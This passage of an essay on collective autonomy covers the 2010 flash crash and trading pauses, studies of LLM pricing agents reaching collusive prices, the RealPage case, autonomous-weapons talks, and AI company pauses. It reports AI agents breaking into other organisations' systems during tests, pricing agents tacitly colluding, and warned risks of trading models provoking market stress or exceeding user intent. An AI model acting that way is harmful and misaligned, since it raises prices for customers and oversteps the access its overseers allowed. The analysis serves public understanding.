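Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so staff now had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Dealers who had to quote prices at all times, but did not want to trade, had made offers to buy or sell at absurd prices, known as stub quotes. With hardly any other offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

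Most prices had returned to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all trades, more than 20,000 in total, at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the share's 2:40 price. An investor whose $40 share had sold for $17 did not get it back, because the price had fallen by less than 60 per cent.

### Why a short pause may have worked

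CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but it also pointed out that the E-Mini stopped falling when the pause began, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied records of individual E-Mini trades and also recommended short pauses. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could. A pause gives slower buyers time to catch up.

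A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. The fund company's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself. The price also depended on whether enough buyers were willing and able to act.

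The regulators took nearly five months to publish this account, and it was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the market through large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The exchange had stopped the fall without knowing about Sarao or the fund company, because its engineers had decided in advance how fast a price could move before trading stopped. A person asked to approve each of those 27,000 trades would not have stopped the fall.

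### Price bands since 2010

The SEC soon introduced pauses for individual shares, and from 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced them. Under the original rules, most large companies' shares could not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit was 10 per cent for most other shares, and both limits doubled at the start and end of the day, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

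If a large company's shares have averaged $40, the price band prevents anyone from selling one for less than $38. If trading does not return to the band within 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes, as Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains. One mistaken trade could trigger the earlier pauses, whereas the band blocks such a trade. The SEC also banned stub quotes, and exchanges adopted fixed rules for cancelling trades so that they would no longer have to choose a cut-off after learning who had lost money.

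The bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when they set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, traded far below the value of their holdings. Because some of those shares had also stopped trading, it was hard to tell what a fund was worth, which discouraged the buyers who would normally have corrected its price. The exchanges later adopted a more standard way to reopen trading, which Markets Media expected to reduce repeated pauses.

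Separate rules stop the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, but prices kept falling for days because investors had good reason to sell. In June 2024, a fault in the software that publishes the price bands let some Berkshire Hathaway shares sell for about $185, when each was worth more than $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

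The safeguard has a respectable record. It hasn't prevented large losses, and nobody should expect it to, but it gives people time to act when the danger comes from speed. Its history is also an example of collective autonomy in a technical field, because regulators and exchanges ran the bands as a trial, changed them after they failed, and made them permanent in 2019.

### High prices without an agreement

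American law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally allows them to watch each other and charge the same high price. Pricing programs may be very good at this.

In a simple example, two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to make. Customers can buy from either seller or buy nothing. Economists often describe such a market with a formula in which a seller's daily sales are 100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1). A is e raised to the power 4 × (2 − the seller's own price), and B is the same expression with the rival's price. The numbers below come from this formula.

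| Prices | Daily sales | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.50 | 47 each | $23.40 each |
| Both charge $1.90 | 37 each | $33.70 each |
| One charges $1.50, the other $1.90 | 75 and 15 | $37.40 and $13.60 |

The lower price, $1.50, is close to what competition would produce, and the higher one, $1.90, is close to what a monopolist would charge. If both sellers charge $1.90, either could earn $3.70 more today by cutting its price to $1.50. But if the rival matches the cut tomorrow, the first seller will have earned $60.80 over the two days instead of $67.40. A seller that expects even one day of retaliation therefore earns more by keeping its price at $1.90. Customers then pay 40 cents more and buy a fifth less than they would at the lower price, even though the two sellers have never communicated.

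Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether software could learn to collude in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, estimates how profitable each one is in a given situation, and increasingly chooses the most profitable. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. But the programs needed very long training and a competitor could easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that firms would use them.

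Large language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents built on GPT-4 into the same kind of simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nothing in the instructions suggested cooperation or revealed that the rival was also a machine.

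The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers then compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and in the second, they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Prices were higher under the first version, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and profits came close to the maximum. A manager could easily write either version without realising that the wording affects how much customers pay.

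Each agent also wrote plans for the next round. Very few sentences in these plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all that did were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and her colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the warnings can raise prices, though it doesn't show how much of the original increase they caused.

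The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two sellers used different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and they divided the markets between them. High prices may be harder to sustain in a real market, since high profits attract new competitors. But firms are starting to use such tools. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

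### The RealPage settlement

The best-known American case about pricing software involved RealPage, a Texas company whose program recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states accused it of using confidential information from competing landlords to make those recommendations. They also said the software had features designed to limit rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

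The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. The company agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, to end the market surveys that gathered such data, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It could still train its software on confidential data that was at least a year old. The deal needed a judge's approval after a period for public comment.

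A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the settlement a green light for algorithmic price-fixing. The law firm MMM Law told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could mostly carry on as before. Because tenants' advocates and landlords' lawyers agree that the settlement changes little, they may well be right, though losing fresh data about rivals should make it harder for the software to align rents.

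The settlement would not address the behaviour that Fish and her colleagues observed. Their agents shared no confidential data and had no common supplier to coordinate their prices. They needed only each other's prices, which shops and landlords must publish to attract customers.

### Hayek, Habermas and systems nobody directs

Markets had no one in charge long before computers, and Friedrich Hayek considered this a strength. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that nobody could gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what her customers will buy, and a foreman knows which machine is idle.

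Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A central planner would need to know all this and would also have to decide whose purposes came first. In a market, Hayek wrote, people pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". A baker can respond to the price of flour and still follow her own plans.

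Hayek's case is a strong argument against the view that self-government requires people to understand or control everything that affects them. It also fits Pettit's view that domination requires a master. If no seller is powerful enough to set the price of tin alone, nobody can raise it to punish a manufacturer for his opinions.

Jürgen Habermas accepted much of this. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he agreed that a large society cannot settle everything by discussion, and that money and administrative power let people coordinate without first convincing each other. But he objected that both spread into matters people need to settle by talking, such as how to bring up children, what schools are for and what members of a community owe one another. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, meaning the shared understandings on which family, culture and public life depend.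 When such matters are decided by price or procedure, people who disagree have nobody to give reasons to.

Housing is a good test of both views. A newcomer who can pay the rent doesn't have to persuade a committee that she deserves a flat, and builders can see from high rents where people want to live. This freedom matters, because residents' committees have often used their power to keep people out. But whether nurses can afford to live near their hospital is also a question about what kind of town the residents want. And if a tenant who has been ill asks for a smaller rent increase, a landlord who knows her might agree, but an agent told to follow the software's recommendation can't.

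Habermas gives no clear rule for deciding which matters belong to the market and which to public discussion, and most people would not want to discuss the price of every flat in public. But a town can leave individual rents to the market and discuss how many homes to build, what protection tenants should have and whether landlords may use pricing software. Hayek's argument is weakest where prices no longer reflect scattered knowledge. In the example of the two sellers, customers buy less because the price is $1.90, although nothing has become scarcer and costs have not risen.

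### When software does the trading

High prices of this kind don't depend on AI. Fish and her colleagues cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with strong cognitive skills also prefer to keep prices high, while less able managers tend to undercut. AI agents are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can return an agent to an earlier moment, change one sentence and see what it does. A regulator could require firms to test their pricing agents against copies of themselves before using them on customers.

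Speed is more clearly a new problem. For a few minutes in May 2010, some share prices did not reflect what anyone knew about the companies. Prices recovered when people had time to check their data and return to the market, which is roughly what Hayek would have predicted. His mechanism depends on people being able to act on what they know, and the trading pause helped them do so again.

The manufacturer who doesn't know why tin is scarce still knows why he is buying less of it, but a firm that gives pricing to a language model may not understand its own decisions. In a 2026 speech that Fish and her colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He said a firm has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

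Trading software can also follow its instructions in a way that defeats the trader's purpose. The fund company in 2010 wanted to protect its investors from falling prices, but its program had only a volume target, so it kept selling even as its own sales helped push prices down. A human trader with the same order might have stopped to consider whether selling at those prices still made sense.

More capable agents could pursue a target in ways their owners never considered. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In December 2025 FINRA warned brokerage firms that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended. Both warnings were about possible behaviour, not crashes that AI agents had already caused. But this possibility is a problem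 for Hayek's defence of undirected markets, which assumes that the purposes competing in a market belong to people. If most buying and selling came to serve targets that nobody had reconsidered, as the argument about gradual disempowerment predicts, a market could satisfy those targets efficiently without widening anyone's freedom.

Slowing the system might help with prices as well as crashes, though the delay would have to be far longer than five seconds. In the two-seller example, a seller that cuts its price gains $3.70 a day until the rival responds, then loses $10.30 for each day of the price war. If the law made the rival wait three days and the price war lasted one day, the price cut would be slightly profitable. If the price war lasted two days, the wait would have to be six days. The retaliation that Fish and her colleagues observed lasted several rounds, so a useful delay might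 have to be long, and it would also stop honest sellers from quickly matching a competitor's lower price.

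## Attempts to agree on limits: autonomous weapons talks and calls to slow AI development

Countries that consider giving up a weapon and companies that consider slowing their AI research both risk falling behind unless their rivals do the same. In November 2026, a UN conference failed to start negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Two months earlier, the heads of rival AI companies had publicly agreed that the industry should control its pace, but the US president refused to slow it down. Both cases bear on collective autonomy because a society does not fully govern itself if it can't stop doing something most of its members want to stop.

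### Temptation and fear

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, describes two different reasons why restraint fails. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon. The tables below use invented numbers to show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
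| A builds | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by building whether or not B builds, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if B does not build and 2 rather than 0 if B does. B reasons in the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if neither built.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

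The only change is that a country that builds alone now gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the weapon is not very useful or disgraces its owner. A no longer wants to cheat, but it may still build out of fear that B will. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

Suppose inspectors have an even chance of discovering a secret programme early enough for the other country to start its own, which leaves both with 2. In the assurance game, A then needs to be only 40 per cent confident that B will hold back, because trusting the wrong partner does less harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, A is tempted to cheat even when it knows what B is doing, but the chance that B will find out and respond removes the temptation. If A cheats while B holds back, A now gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3.5, which is less than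 the 4 it would get from mutual restraint. Inspections have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a version of the assurance game, in which A will hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will. If inspectors caught fewer than one cheat in three, A would again do better by cheating.

Governments seldom agree on the payoffs of limiting a weapon, and inspectors can't settle that disagreement. A government that thinks the weapon will decide the next war sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by building the weapon whatever others do, while another sees an assurance game, in which it prefers to hold back as long as others do too.

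### A week in Geneva

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years.

A group of government experts finished a list of possible elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los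 países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

Before the convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The seven countries wanted a treaty within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported a slower plan, with a 2028 deadline, early in the week. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

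Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the whole conference was informal. Løvold describes how the text then shrank. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded every important part of the plan. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept this, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but Tariq Rauf, a former UN nuclear official, gave the same account of the wording in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

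The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. This is a small step forward, because their previous task, recorded in a UN report (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". But Russia and the United States will each have another veto when the experts finish.

Reports differ on how much Washington was to blame. Løvold describes both powers as whittling away at the text all week. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. Either way, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. The European position is also unclear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European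 states were willing to accept a new protocol. In October, France had joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", but this did not amount to support for a treaty.

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough, since it already prohibits an army from attacking civilians with a drone, whether a person or a machine chose the target. But existing law lets commanders decide how much they need to understand about a weapon before they release it. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. A treaty could require that knowledge, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition does, instead of leaving a court to decide afterwards what the commander should have known.

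There is also a reasonable case for consensus. A treaty that binds only countries without advanced weapons would make little difference on the battlefield, and a rule that keeps Russia and the United States in the talks might eventually produce a treaty they obey. But in Geneva, consensus required a major concession. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and they had to accept a text that doesn't promise any.

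### Why lasers were easier

In October 1995, members of the same convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. American and Chinese developers had already built such weapons, and the convention required consensus then too.

Blinding lasers resembled the assurance game. An army can stop an enemy soldier in many other ways, and few commanders wanted to face a weapon that might blind thousands of their own troops. Governments also kept the ban narrow, so they can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these may damage someone's eyes by accident. The protocol has no inspectors, but governments could manage without them because they had so little to gain from cheating.

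Autonomous weapons are much more tempting because they can attack without a radio link that an enemy could jam. An army that gave them up while its enemy kept them would have good reason to fear the 0 in the table. Cheating is also hard to detect, because soldiers could load different software onto a drone the day after an inspector examined it and found that it waits for an operator's order. Wreckage sometimes provides evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone had no antenna for an operator to use. But wreckage can be examined only after an attack, and a drone with an antenna could still choose targets by itself.

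The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. This seems more promising than a general ban because it would still allow systems that shoot down missiles, which governments are least likely to give up. The ban on weapons that target people would be difficult to verify, though, since a drone trained to find soldiers may look exactly like one trained to find vehicles.

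Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as countries did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiations on these weapons within the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006) reproduces their text. Four of those six also sponsored the 2026 proposal. When the convention's members didn't agree, Norway invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere. After meetings in Oslo, Lima, Vienna and Wellington, those countries adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

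That treaty has led many countries to destroy their stocks of cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. A treaty that only willing states join can put moral pressure on outsiders and limit its own members, but a member won't feel safer under it if its most dangerous neighbour stays out.

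Negotiations might also begin inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 a majority of members, 65 or more, can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The campaign counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, though it did so before the text was final. Even if a majority called the conference, Russia could attend and object again, because Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way governments adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

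### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

AI companies can slow down without a treaty, and Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma predicts this kind of retreat, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers and its influence over how others build AI without delaying the technology much.

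Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had cancelled a public release planned for October.

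These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals carry on. But each followed a failure that threatened the company itself. A company that can't control its own agents has a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it would give up an advantage to protect everyone else. The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model on 3 September.

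Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed more lasting measures on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

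This kind of agreement is easy to give, and an executive who planned to cheat would also give it. The evaluators are the most useful part of Amodei's proposal because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their word. They would need access to unreleased models and training plans, and permission to report a breach to someone who could act on it. An evaluator who may report only to the company's own board would not reassure rivals. The example with inspectors also assumed that a country could respond in time. If a company can gain a decisive lead in a few weeks, a report after three months would come too late.

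President Donald Trump brought six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to the White House on 29 September to sign an accord. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make companies more careful, but it doesn't commit them to slow down. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

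The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks about AI. In November, during the Geneva conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, Antena 3 reports, though Washington still hesitated to accept a treaty. Such talks might build trust between leaders, but without inspections or consequences they don't reduce the temptation to cheat.

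### How much AI research does AI do?

An agreement about pace needs a way to tell when development is too fast. Amodei and others worry most about AI that helps to build its successors, since each improvement could speed up the next. The companies publish measures of AI's role in this work, and a future agreement might use them to trigger a pause.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work, so the figure does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the laboratory. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to judge who was leading.

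Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would not show how much faster research had become. Suppose 100 days of research include 26 days of work that Claude could do instantly and without supervision. The other 74 days would remain, so the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If people needed a quarter of those 26 days to check Claude's work, the gain would fall to about 1.24 times. AI may also speed up some of the work in the other 74 days, which would raise the figure.

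Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. Much of that code may be routine, with programmers writing a smaller amount of difficult code themselves. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. They studied software in general, so AI laboratories may gain more, but their results are a good reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of progress.

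OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In an outside test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases and used models from earlier in the year, so it can't establish what the newest systems do.

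A company that had to pause when its score reached, say, 50 per cent would have a reason to keep the score just below that. It could reclassify some of Claude's projects as led by people without changing how anyone worked. Such a measure can limit companies only if outsiders define it and check the records.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown fear that less scrupulous rivals would take the lead. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones didn't, the United States might be unable to influence the rules or defend itself. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both sides can check. It also assumes that the leading country would control what it had built. If a government believed that powerful AI was likely to escape its makers, it would no longer assign a payoff of 5 to building it first, and the prisoner's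 dilemma would become an assurance game or an even safer one. A government that doubts the danger will still expect the payoff of 5. Amodei's argument therefore depends on evidence about the risk as well as on inspections.

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. If AI could soon produce a medicine that saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. Supporters of a pause can answer that a catastrophe might kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a pause that cut the chance of this by one in 160,000 would save as many lives on average as the delay would lose. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same reasoning would justify another pause when the first one ended, and then another. It is fairer to judge a pause by how people would use the time. Six months would be easier to defend if they used it to repair a known weakness in how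 companies contain their AI agents, rather than just waiting.

The third objection is that slowing AI could concentrate power. If the leading companies agreed to limit what they build, they would closely resemble a cartel, and newcomers might never catch up. American competition law would probably block such an agreement unless Congress permitted it. A company that withholds a model from the public can also keep using it internally. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Withholding a dangerous model may be right, but it widens the gap between what the company can do and what everyone else can do.

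Governments could also gain too much power. To enforce a worldwide limit, they would need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what the chips are used for, and a state could use that information against its critics. But a race also favours the few companies that can afford it, so this objection is best understood as being about how to slow down, not whether to. Public rules, independent inspectors and an expiry date for the limit would reduce the danger, while a private agreement among those leading the race would increase it.

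### Who is limiting whom

Castoriadis thought that an autonomous society needs self-limitation more than any other. Unlike people who believe that God gave them their laws and set limits on them, its members know that they make their own laws and that nothing outside will stop them from making terrible ones, so they have to set limits themselves. Castoriadis admired an Athenian procedure that let any citizen prosecute the proposer of an unlawful decree, even after the assembly had voted for it. The citizens had created this check on their own mistakes and could change it openly.

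The Geneva talks fit this idea badly. Governments made the decisions, and according to Stop Killer Robots, they excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because states outside the convention had been unable to take part. Consensus has some appeal for anyone who values autonomy, because no country has to obey a rule it rejected. It is close to unanimous democracy, the only kind Robert Paul Wolff thought compatible with autonomy. In Geneva, though, the consensus rule let Russia decide what 127 other governments could start together. Those governments can still agree to binding rules elsewhere, and if they don't, they will share the blame with Russia.

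When the companies paused, only they were exercising self-limitation. Executives chose when to stop, what the pauses covered and when to resume, while most of the people at risk learned about the pauses afterwards. A factory owner who stops polluting a river for two weeks helps the town, but the townspeople gain no power over the river. Hegel doubted that private moral resolve could change much for long without institutions to enforce it. Anthropic's abandoned pledge supports him, because the company made the promise on its own and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

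A self-governing people can choose to take a risk, and Americans elected Trump, so his refusal to slow AI might seem more democratic than any of these pauses. Castoriadis would object to the reason, that a rival leaves no choice, because it appeals to necessity. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. Competition is real, and a government may decide after open debate that it outweighs the danger, but a government that treats the race as outside its control has not made that decision.

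Legislators can set limits that companies can't drop when a competitor catches up. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law won't slow AI development, but elected representatives passed it in public, and voters who think it too weak or too strict can press them to change it.
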